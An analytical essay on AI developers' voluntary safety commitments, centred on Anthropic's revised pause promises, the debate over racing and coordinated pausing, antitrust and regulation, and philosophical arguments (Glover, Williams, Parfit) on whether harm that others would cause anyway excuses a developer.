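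These rules make it harder for Anthropic to use the argument quietly. Its earlier clause didn't say who had to approve a decision to lower safeguards. But the new rules don't apply until Anthropic itself decides that the industry's risk is high. The old clause also committed it to invest significantly in making the case for regulation, while the new rules only require it to describe its efforts, however small.

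The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* reports that Anthropic would no longer stop developing a dangerous model if a competitor had already released a comparable one. The change went further, as Mowshowitz points out, because Anthropic may now be the first to cross a threshold, while the old clause applied when another developer had crossed it or was about to.

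### Three commitments that depend on competitors

Anthropic retained some promises to delay, but made them conditional on its competitors' position. These promises apply to "highly capable" models, which in February meant models that could compress two years of AI progress into one. None of Anthropic's promises cover the situation in the last row of the table.

| What Anthropic knows | What it promises |
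| --- | --- |
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model | To make a strong argument that the risk is contained, and to delay as needed while its lead is significant |
| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | To match or exceed their protection, and to delay as needed |
| Strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could match at a similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
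| Competitors are close, and at least one is careless or hard to assess | No promise to delay |

That last situation is what worries people most about a race, and it may also be the most common. A clear lead would be unusual, because the leading American companies have recently overtaken each other within weeks. It would also be unusual for every competitor to be careful. If four competitors each had an independent 80% chance of making a strong argument, all four would do so only 41% of the time.

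Anthropic has no duty to delay when it can't tell what its competitors are doing, because each of its promises to delay applies only if there is clear or strong evidence about them. It handled uncertainty about its own model differently, treating Claude Opus 4 as dangerous when it couldn't tell whether it was. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack enough information and will have to use its judgement.

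Anthropic has since revised its definition of "highly capable" twice. Under the April definition, a model would qualify if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at up to five times their cost. The threshold would also be crossed if AI progress was twice as fast as it would have been without AI's help, and automation was a plausible reason.

In July, Anthropic decided that speeding up progress with AI would not meet its threshold if overall progress was constant or slowing. Suppose progress would have fallen to half its present speed without AI, and AI exactly makes up the difference. This could have met the April definition, since progress is twice as fast as it would otherwise be, but it doesn't meet the July one because the overall pace hasn't changed. The revision is reasonable because Anthropic wants the threshold to mark the start of dramatic self-improvement,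 and a steady trend may well stay steady. But it also postpones the point at which the first two promises apply.

In April, Anthropic also added that it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the table doesn't cover. The company called the change mostly a clarification. It had dropped its obligation to pause but had always kept the right to do so.

### Karnofsky's case

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, had helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023. He hoped they would push companies to finish safeguards in time and give lawmakers tested practices to copy, and he didn't see a long voluntary pause as one of the main goals. METR's original proposal even let a cautious developer continue scaling in some circumstances if others were racing ahead, as long as it openly admitted that doing so was no longer safe.

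He argues that a developer that slows down alone mostly helps companies that care less about safety. He expects some of those close behind to welcome the chance, and thinks a pause would probably help them raise money and recruit staff. He adds that the leader in a race is often the most credible in proposing a draw. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had also suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulation.

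One of Karnofsky's arguments starts from Anthropic's "zone of ambiguity", which he calls the "grey zone", where a developer can show neither that the risk is low nor that it is high. He had imagined that a model would cross a single line, at which point the developer would recognise the danger early enough to act and have enough evidence to raise the alarm. He changed his mind because of Claude Opus 4. More than nine months after applying the ASL-3 protections, Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

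A developer that stops at the start of the grey zone therefore appears to be raising a false alarm. It may also lose its lead before the evidence arrives. An open-weight model overtook Claude Opus 4 in general ability after 64 days. If Anthropic had paused in May 2025 to wait for proof, it would still have been waiting in February 2026, and by then it might have had more trouble getting anyone to listen.

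Karnofsky also distrusts promises made years in advance, because they may force a company to work on a goal that turns out to matter less than something else. He worries that Anthropic's focus on protecting model weights distracted it from many small improvements to its general security. He also felt that the old policy put pressure on Anthropic's judgement of its own models. He prefers public goals that are ambitious but achievable, because staff will work hard to avoid the embarrassment of missing them.

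He does not rule out a unilateral pause. He has written privately about circumstances that might justify one, but doubts that anyone could define them well enough in advance to make a binding promise.

### Broken promises

Habryka accepts much of this. He thinks the old policy was obviously unworkable for a company with Anthropic's aims, and that Anthropic was right to abandon it. But he also thinks people should hold the company accountable, because it benefited from a promise it then broke. The promise made it easier for employees who cared about safety to justify working there, and made critics readier to leave the company alone.

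Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who studies AI risk, adds that people rely on a commitment precisely when circumstances make it hard to keep. He suspects the policy also helped companies argue for voluntary measures when governments were more willing to consider strict rules. If he is right, the promise did harm even before Anthropic broke it, because governments passed up an opportunity they may not get again.

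Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic, conceded that the early policy and many employees' statements had made the commitments sound much more ironclad than they were, and that this deserved criticism. But he disputed the point about regulation, arguing that companies were testing these promises so that lawmakers could copy the ones that worked, and that it was useful to discover the flaws before the promises became law.

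Karnofsky replies to the complaint about trust by saying that people should judge a revision by whether it improves the policy. He thinks it should be somewhat hard for a company to change its promises, and points out that this rewrite took a year of effort. He also regrets that people treated the first version as sacred. This fairly describes what he intended, but it doesn't answer someone who took a job at Anthropic, or stopped criticising it, because an employee described the promise as binding.

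Mowshowitz praises Anthropic for announcing the change before it had to break the promise in practice. But he no longer accepts calling anything in the policy a "commitment" and prefers "intention". His doubt also matters for Anthropic's new plans, because a promise to match a careful competitor works only if the competitor believes it.

### The signal to others

Mowshowitz also expects other companies to be less willing to make sacrifices for safety now that Anthropic has endorsed the logic of a race. He fears that developers will use the existence of a worse developer as an excuse for going ahead with almost any model. Karnofsky thinks the change gives up very little, because he doesn't believe that such a policy would have made any frontier company slow down significantly. He thinks that keeping the promise until the last moment and then invoking the escape clause would have sent a worse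 signal. He believes other companies would have learned that they could drop any promise that became inconvenient, and he doubts that the public would have been alarmed.

Williams and Freund disagree with Karnofsky partly about whether a promise can influence a company that would probably break it. Williams and Freund doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused, but still think the promise had some value, because breaking it would have drawn scrutiny from the public and perhaps from regulators. Even if a company would break such a promise nine times out of ten, the tenth case could matter a great deal, and in the other nine the prospect of embarrassment might make the company finish its safeguards sooner. Karnofsky would reply that the same prospect tempts the company to declare its model safe.

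How to handle unclear danger is just as contested. Karnofsky and Chris Painter of METR agree that the danger may never become obvious all at once. Karnofsky therefore opposes tying a pause to a threshold that nobody can locate. Painter worries about removing fixed thresholds because, without them, danger could rise slowly with no single moment that sets off an alarm, and a company may never find the right day to stop. Williams and Freund add that a pause could itself have been credible evidence that Anthropic took the risk seriously, and might have led others to act.

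Both sides have a case, but a developer has more choices than stopping or carrying on as before. When Anthropic was uncertain about the danger of Claude Opus 4, it added safeguards and sold the model anyway. Such uncertainty is a strong objection to an open-ended pause that begins as soon as a developer can't rule out danger, but a much weaker objection to a precaution that the developer can keep up until the evidence improves.

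Mowshowitz wrote that he would publicly admit his prediction was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at an important cost to itself. The six-week delay that Anthropic announced in November only partly tests that prediction. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Amodei described the company's delays as costly, but six weeks is a short time. Still, Anthropic delayed without any promise requiring it to, which lends some support to Karnofsky's view that a company can act cautiously when it judges the moment to be right.

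### The duty to ask for regulation

If stopping alone would hurt any company too much, the obvious remedy is a rule that binds them all. Williams and Freund argue that Anthropic's own logic should therefore have led it to push harder for regulation. I.M.J. McInnis, one of Karnofsky's readers, made the same point more angrily. McInnis thought the leading companies were partly responsible for the lack of political will, which Karnofsky had treated as a given. McInnis wanted Amodei to say openly that a pause was possible and desirable, instead of dismissing the idea at the start of his essays, as he often had.

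Karnofsky replies that the new policy gives lawmakers an honest message, since companies can't keep the risk low without their help. But he has also observed that lawmakers find it much easier to require what companies already do. Mowshowitz uses this observation to argue against him that if law tends to follow practice, a company that commits to less makes strict laws less likely.

Amodei has since given his critics part of what they wanted. In September he called for the industry to slow down, and in November he called for binding limits. But he still considers stopping AI development altogether infeasible and undesirable, because he thinks authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

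### A mixed verdict

Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first but came to see it more favourably. They compare three courses Anthropic could have taken. It could have kept its promise, paused and fallen behind. It could have kept the promise and used the escape clause, which would have tempted it to claim that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. Or it could have dropped the promise, explained why and offered something in return. Williams and Freund prefer the third, and they value the Risk Reports particularly because these also cover some models Anthropic uses only internally.

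Critics think Anthropic could have promised more without giving up much, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or a board vote before it releases models above a certain capability. They also object that the company still sets its own goals and judges whether it has met them.

An early result shows both the promise and the weakness of this approach. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company wanted an internal method that could find ways past its chemical and biological weapons filters at least as well as the combined participants in its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to find flaws. It finished on 6 October, ahead of its 1 January 2027 deadline. In February it had only moderate confidence of succeeding, so the goal was not trivial. But Anthropic judged the result itself, and meeting the goal didn't require it to delay a model.

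### Leaders, matching and joint pauses

A promise that binds only a clear leader avoids Karnofsky's main objection, because a developer with a long lead can stop for a while without letting a careless rival overtake it. But the size of the lead limits how long it can stop. If it is six months ahead and needs to stay at least two months ahead, it can pause for four months at most. Rivals may also catch up sooner than it expects, so it has to keep estimating how advanced their unreleased models are.

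Matching promises have a different weakness. If company A promises to adopt a safeguard once company B does, and B promises the same about A, both can keep their promises forever without adopting it. One of them could break the deadlock by adopting the safeguard for, say, six months and keeping it only if the other follows. The time limit reduces what the first company loses if the other does not. A matching promise also needs a safeguard that both companies can describe and check, such as a filter that blocks a certain share of test requests.

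In 2023, Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a more ambitious scheme called coordinated pausing. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer pauses certain work, and the other developers pause related work once they learn of the result. They all resume only after adequate precautions are in place. Developers could do this voluntarily, by formal agreement, through a single auditor who tests all their models, or because the law requires it.

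Coordinated pausing would remove the advantage that a rival gains when one company stops alone. But it doesn't remove the grey zone, where a developer can neither prove that a model is dangerous nor rule it out. If a model fails whenever its developer can't rule out danger, the industry would have had to pause in May 2025 and might not have been able to resume for a long time. If failure requires proof of danger, the pause may come too late. False alarms also do more harm, because each one stops every developer. If five developers each have an independent 5% chance of a false alarm in a year, there is a 23% chance that all five will have to stop because of one.

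### Competition law

Alaga and Schuett identified antitrust law as a particular obstacle. The US Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement between leading companies to delay their products could look like one. Safety may be a weak defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a professional society of engineers that had forbidden its members to compete on price. The society argued that competitive bidding would lead to poor and dangerous work, but the Court refused to consider whether competition itself was bad for the public.

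Under antitrust law, a company can still delay a model on its own, and competitors can generally lobby together for a law that would bind them all. They can also develop technical safety standards together, which courts usually judge by their overall effect on competition. An agreement on how fast to train or when to release, which a joint slowdown would require, is legally riskier. A public offer to slow down if competitors do the same also carries some risk, because regulators can object to an invitation to collude even if nobody accepts it.

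A government that wanted companies to coordinate could reduce this problem by passing an exemption, or by stating in advance that it would not challenge a particular plan. It could also impose the slowdown itself, in which case the companies would not need an agreement.

### Verification

Companies must also be able to tell whether others are keeping their word. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma with developers A and B, B had reason to stay strict if the chance of another round was at least one in three. That assumed A would always notice when B became lax. If A notices each breach only with probability *d*, and never accuses B wrongly, the chance of another round must be at least

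1 / (1 + 2d)

If A detects half of the breaches, the chance of another round has to be at least 50% for cooperation to hold. If A detects one in ten, the chance has to be at least 83%. Two companies that expect to compete for many years might therefore cooperate even with poor detection. Companies that expect the race to end soon, because the next model might decide it, need to detect breaches much more reliably.

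A promise not to release a model is easy to check because everyone can see a release. A promise not to train one is harder to check. A long training run uses a great deal of computing power, but outsiders can't easily tell what a data centre is training. If a company promises not to use a new model to help build the next one, outsiders may not know when it starts doing so, and an evaluator would need access to staff and internal records.

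The evaluators who began work in late 2026 are therefore important, even though there are few of them. METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, which makes it a little like the single auditor in Alaga and Schuett's scheme. But the terms the two companies announced cover access and publication, and don't include a joint pause.

Reliable verification could also reduce the precautions developers need. Anthropic recommends that companies protect the weights of their most capable models against the strongest plausible attackers, but allows an exception for attackers who are themselves under a credible industry-wide safety regime. If rivals can trust each other's safeguards, a theft by one of them is less dangerous, so they don't all need to defend against each other.

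### From voluntary agreements to law

An open letter called "Pacing the Frontier" came out in July 2026, and Amodei used a similar title for his first essay in September. The Associated Press reported that the White House accord, which six companies signed later that month, covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. A company can do all of this without slowing down. The accord is voluntary, so a company that breaks it risks damaging its reputation and displeasing the president, but not a penalty in court.

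On 30 November Amodei proposed that the law should have at least five elements:

1. Risk assessments.
2. Testing and auditing.
3. Evaluators based inside the companies.
4. Speed limits to prevent AI systems from improving themselves without human involvement.
5. Limits on the pace of frontier development.

This goes well beyond the accord. Scripps News reports that the risk assessments would also cover models that companies use only internally, and that government agencies or outside organisations would carry out mandatory tests. Mowshowitz notes that Amodei presents the list as a minimum and opposes broad preemption, which would let a federal law override state rules.

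A law of this kind would answer much of Karnofsky's case against stopping alone. American rivals couldn't exploit a pause that also applied to them, and companies wouldn't need to negotiate an agreement that might break competition law. But lawmakers would still have to decide how much evidence of danger justifies a delay. A company would also have a reason to lobby for limits that hurt its competitors more than itself.

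The law wouldn't apply to developers in other countries. If the best American models are about six months ahead of the best Chinese ones, American companies could together slow down by a few months and keep a lead, just as a single company with a clear lead could. A longer slowdown would require China to take part or the United States to lengthen its lead. Amodei wants both, through talks on safety and continued export controls on the technology China needs. He also welcomed a new hotline on which the two governments can report AI incidents to each other, though it doesn't limit what either country builds.

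In October, Anthropic also set a goal of publishing a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). The company argued that rules against releasing dangerous models may not be enough if research itself moves too quickly.

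## Is a developer excused if the harm would have happened anyway?

Suppose developer A is right about its rivals. Developer B already offers an equally capable model without effective safeguards, anyone who wants to misuse a model could easily switch to B's, and B will not add safeguards or withdraw its model whatever A does. A drops its own safeguards, and an attacker uses A's model to kill thousands of people. A can truthfully say that the attacker would otherwise have used B's model. Philosophers have disagreed since at least the 1970s about whether anything is wrong with replies like this.

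### The chemical weapons scientist

The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this excuse in a 1975 essay, "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It". One of his main examples is a scientist who takes a job improving chemical and biological weapons. The scientist admits that it would be better if his country did no such research, but points out, correctly, that someone else will do it if he refuses. Glover notes that a person could defend almost any wicked job this way, since somebody will always be willing to work as a hired killer or a police torturer.

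Still, Glover finds the excuse hard to dismiss, because he defends consequentialism, the view that an act's results make it right or wrong. He doesn't think it helps to ask "What if everyone did that?" Following the philosopher David Lyons, he argues that a fair version of the question has to describe the situation fully, by asking what would happen if every scientist took such a job whenever someone equally qualified would otherwise take it. The answer is still that taking the job makes no difference.

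Glover thinks the scientist should consider the effects of refusing more carefully. Refusing would free him to do useful research that his replacement in the weapons job might not have done. It might also make weapons work slightly less respectable among his colleagues, and he could campaign against it without seeming a hypocrite. Glover also describes spirals, in which each person's act influences the next, as when people selling a falling currency frighten others into selling. One refusal could help to start a spiral, though nobody can predict when a spiral will begin.

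These side effects give an AI developer reason to doubt that its restriction achieves nothing. They don't help if A has the facts right. Glover accepts that side effects won't always settle the matter. He imagines an obscure scientist with a large family and almost no chance of other work, for whom side effects might even favour taking the job.

Glover is much less forgiving when harm comes in degrees. In his example, 100 bandits raid a village where 100 people are eating, and each bandit steals one villager's lunch, a bowl of 100 beans. A week later the bandits have moral doubts, so each takes one bean from every bowl instead. No villager could notice the loss of a single bean, but they all end up just as hungry as before. Glover concludes that if 100 such acts together make a noticeable difference, each act accounts for a hundredth of the harm. An extra vote in an election that is already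 decided is different, because it has no effect on who wins.

Each additional person who uses a poorly guarded model adds to the expected harm from accidents, as in the example of the beans. Deliberate misuse is more like the example of the vote if one unrestricted model is as dangerous as two.

### George's job

Two years before Glover's essay, the philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a chemist in a similar position. The University of Notre Dame's *Bernard Williams, “Against Utilitarianism”* describes George, who has just finished his doctorate, is in poor health and can't find work. The strain is harming his small children. An older chemist offers to get him a job in a laboratory that does research on chemical warfare. George opposes such weapons, but if he refuses, the job will go to someone who has no scruples and will pursue the research with more zeal.

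George has a better reason to accept the job than Glover's scientist does, because George's refusal would speed up the research. The scientist can say only that refusing would achieve nothing. In the debate about AI, the scientist's excuse matches the futility version of the argument, and George's matches the perverse-effect version.

Bernard Williams thought that under utilitarianism, a form of consequentialism that aims at the greatest overall welfare, George should take the job. According to Pomona College's *Utilitarianism and Integrity* (2021), he objected that utilitarianism makes people responsible for too much, including what others do, and that nobody can think like a utilitarian and keep their integrity.

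If he is right about responsibility, A can decline to build a dangerous model without being responsible for everything B does afterwards. His point about integrity fits a person better than a company. An engineer who gives up a lifelong conviction to work on dangerous systems may lose something that no calculation of results includes, but it's less clear that a company has convictions of this kind.

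Glover replies that people who refuse may keep their own hands clean but leave others worse off, as would happen if A's withdrawal led to more deaths. He thinks we can admire the character of someone who refuses and still think the decision was wrong.

### Two gunmen

Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) offers a reply that doesn't depend on an agent's wish to stay out of wrongdoing. It begins with a strict test, under which an act harms people only if they would have been better off had the agent acted differently. Parfit defends the matching test for benefits with an example about 100 trapped miners. Four people are enough to rescue them, and four are ready. A fifth could join them and claim a fifth of the credit, equal to 20 lives, or go elsewhere and save ten people alone. The fifth person should obviously go elsewhere, because what matters is the difference he makes, and the miners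 will be rescued without him.

The strict test is hard to accept when two gunmen shoot a man at the same moment and either shot alone would have killed him. By that test, neither gunman harms him, but Parfit thinks it absurd to conclude that neither acts wrongly. He argues that an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm someone. He limits the guilty group to the smallest one whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently, which in this case is the two gunmen.

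If developers A and B both release unrestricted models, and one such model is as dangerous as two, they could have avoided the danger only by both holding back. Under Parfit's rule, they belong to the same guilty group, and neither is excused by the other's release.

But the rule doesn't condemn everyone who acts second. In another of Parfit's cases, X tricks a man into drinking poison that will kill him painfully within minutes. Y knows this, and saves someone else's life in a way that unavoidably kills the man, but painlessly. Parfit thinks Y does the right thing and X is the real murderer, because Y would not have killed the man if X had not poisoned him. If Y would have killed him anyway, both would have acted wrongly.

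By analogy, A has a defence if it would have kept its safeguards had B kept its own, and if relaxing them does some real good, but not if it always intended to release and was using B as an excuse. OpenAI's marginal-risk clause at least resembles the defensible case, because it applies only once a rival has acted. Meta's 2025 test was closer to the case of the gunmen, because each of two rivals could have cited the other as its justification. Outsiders can rarely tell what a company would have done if its rival had been more careful.

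### Parfit's change of mind

Four years later, Parfit rejected his own solution in a rough draft, *What We Together Do* (Parfit, 1988). He wrote that "the mistake was mine" and that we never need to appeal to the effects of what people do together. He now thought that the gunmen act wrongly together, but that neither gunman does individually if we judge each act by its actual results.

Whether the gunmen deserve blame is a separate question that depends on what each intended and had reason to believe. If neither knew about the other, both attempted murder, and it would be fair to punish each as much as a successful murderer. If they agreed to shoot, each made it more likely that the other would, so each did make a difference.

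In the case closest to A's, each gunman expects the other to shoot, but they have no agreement. Parfit thinks that if there is any chance the other will hold back, each should hold back too, because this can't make things worse and might save the victim. He makes an exception when holding back alone has a downside. The gunman, or the developer, then has to weigh that downside against the chance of doing some good.

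Most AI restrictions fall under that exception, since they cost the developer money and block some legitimate users. But even a small chance of doing good may matter a lot. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit argues that a nuclear engineer should not ignore a one-in-a-million chance of killing a million people. Suppose an AI catastrophe would kill a million people, and A is 99% sure that its restriction is pointless. In the remaining 1% of cases, the restriction lowers the yearly chance of the catastrophe by 0.4 percentage points. It then saves 40 lives a year on average.

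If A were certain that its restriction was pointless, then on Parfit's later view it could be blamed for little except its motives for lifting the restriction. A developer that removes a useless filter so that biologists can get answers seems less blameworthy than one that was looking for an excuse to cut costs.

Parfit later gave up his earlier solution, but it can still be defended. Petersson (2004), in *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics*, argues that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if merely taking part in a group has no moral weight of its own.

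### Several sufficient causes in law

Courts usually ask whether the harm would have happened but for the defendant's act. By that test, neither gunman caused the man's death. Parfit's draft quotes the legal scholars H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, who wrote that in such cases the test "must break down altogether" unless courts also consider whether an act would generally have been sufficient to cause the harm.

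Williams and colleagues describe a worker who is exposed to asbestos at five mines over his career, when exposure at any two is enough to cause mesothelioma, a deadly cancer. If one mine had protected him, exposure at the other four would still have made him ill, so each company can argue that its own failure made no difference. In some jurisdictions, courts would hold every company liable anyway.

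Parfit's rule about the smallest group doesn't work well here because four of the five mines would have had to protect the worker to save him, and there are five different groups of four. Parfit noticed the same problem when five rescuers do a job that needs only four, and admitted that his rule needed a further claim. A simpler argument for holding every mine liable is that if companies could excuse themselves by pointing to each other, each would be safer from a lawsuit when more of the others were negligent.

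Real asbestos cases often differ because nobody can tell which exposure caused the disease. In 2002 Britain's highest court let workers in that position claim damages from employers that had negligently exposed them.

The asbestos example applies best to AI when several models contribute to the same injury. Williams and colleagues mention sexualised images made without a person's consent. Suppose someone uses company A's model to create such an image and company B's to make it more convincing. Both models have contributed, and it would be hard to excuse either company on the grounds that the other's model might have been enough.

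The example is a much weaker argument against A if an attacker used only B's model, because A is then like a mine where the worker never worked. A's lax safeguards may have been wrong, but they didn't contribute to this injury.

If the attacker used A's model, B's model was only an alternative he didn't need. A can't claim that B also contributed to the harm, as the mines can claim about each other. A has to ask the court to excuse it because of something that never happened, like a driver who hits a pedestrian and says the next car would have hit him anyway. The victims could still lose for other reasons, since they might have to show that A owed them a duty of care and that the attacker's own crime doesn't relieve A of responsibility.

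Williams and colleagues think the case for liability may be particularly strong if a company recognises a risk, introduces safeguards and later weakens them because of a competitor. Such a company could hardly claim that the harm was unforeseeable. A precautionary designation might be evidence that the developer recognised the risk, even though it shows only that the developer couldn't rule the danger out. If OpenAI used its marginal-risk clause, it would have to announce the change publicly, which would give a claimant more evidence.

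A developer that has designated its model as dangerous may therefore have a legal reason to keep its safeguards, whatever its rivals do. The prospect of liability could also discourage less careful companies from testing their models or recording their doubts, unless courts also penalise them for failing to look for dangers. Williams and colleagues treat the liability as a real risk in principle, but they do not analyse the law in full.

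### Careless virus laboratories

The LessWrong post that compares AI developers with careless virus laboratories makes the moral objection more bluntly. Its author thinks a laboratory's poor security obviously doesn't become more acceptable because another laboratory is equally careless. The author concedes that "everyone else is doing it" is sometimes a fair excuse, but doubts that most people would accept it from someone who puts everyone's life at risk.

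The laboratory comparison weakens marginal reasoning less than it appears to. Leaks from two laboratories are separate accidents, so a second careless laboratory nearly doubles the risk, and anyone who calculated its marginal risk correctly would condemn it. The comparison fits loss of control, but not misuse by someone who needs only one model. A closer match for that kind of misuse would be a laboratory that was careless with a virus already spreading everywhere, and its excuse would be much more plausible.

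The author's objections to marginal risk as a general policy are stronger. Developers should be coordinating so that nobody builds systems with unacceptable risks, and judging each system only by the risk it adds does not reduce the total risk. A company can also make any single increase look acceptable by taking smaller, more frequent steps while keeping the same overall pace.

None of this shows that one developer does wrong by removing a safeguard that has become useless. The author seems to accept this, explaining in the comments that the criticism was aimed at marginal risk as an institution, not at particular people's reasons for their work.

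### Improving the odds

One reader objected that nobody justifies building advanced AI by claiming to add little risk, and that developers build it because they believe they are improving the odds of a good future. Several companies do rely on the claim that they add little risk, in the marginal-risk clauses of their safety policies. But the objection fairly describes why a company like Anthropic, which thinks careful developers should not fall behind careless ones, says it stays at the frontier.

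A developer that claims to add little risk is saying that the world would be about as dangerous without it. Claiming to improve the odds goes further, because it means the world would be more dangerous without the developer. If that is true, the developer needs no excuse, because it is doing good, as George might by taking the job.

A also has much more to prove. To show that it adds little risk of misuse, A needs evidence about B's model, B's safeguards and how readily misusers switch between models. To show that it improves the odds, A has to compare the actual world with one in which A had stayed behind the frontier or never existed.

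Suppose the chance of catastrophe would be 10% without A. A's own systems add 1 percentage point, and rivals hurrying to keep up with A add another 2. To lower the overall risk, A has to reduce it by more than 3 points in other ways, perhaps through safety research, laws it helps to pass, or good practices that rivals copy. Evidence that B's model is badly guarded doesn't show that A provides any of these benefits. Nobody can observe the world without A, and the people who know most about A's influence often have jobs or shares that depend on the answer.

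A developer will also find it hard to claim both that it improves the odds and that dropping a safeguard would leave the total risk unchanged. If it improves the odds partly because rivals copy its safeguards, rivals may also copy it when it drops one. To assume they won't, the developer would have to explain why they copy only its safeguards.

Even a convincing case for a developer's existence wouldn't justify everything it does. George might slow down chemical weapons research by taking the job, but that wouldn't give him a reason to make a particular weapon deadlier. Likewise, a developer that makes the world safer overall still has to show that removing a particular safeguard does no harm, or does enough good to outweigh the harm.
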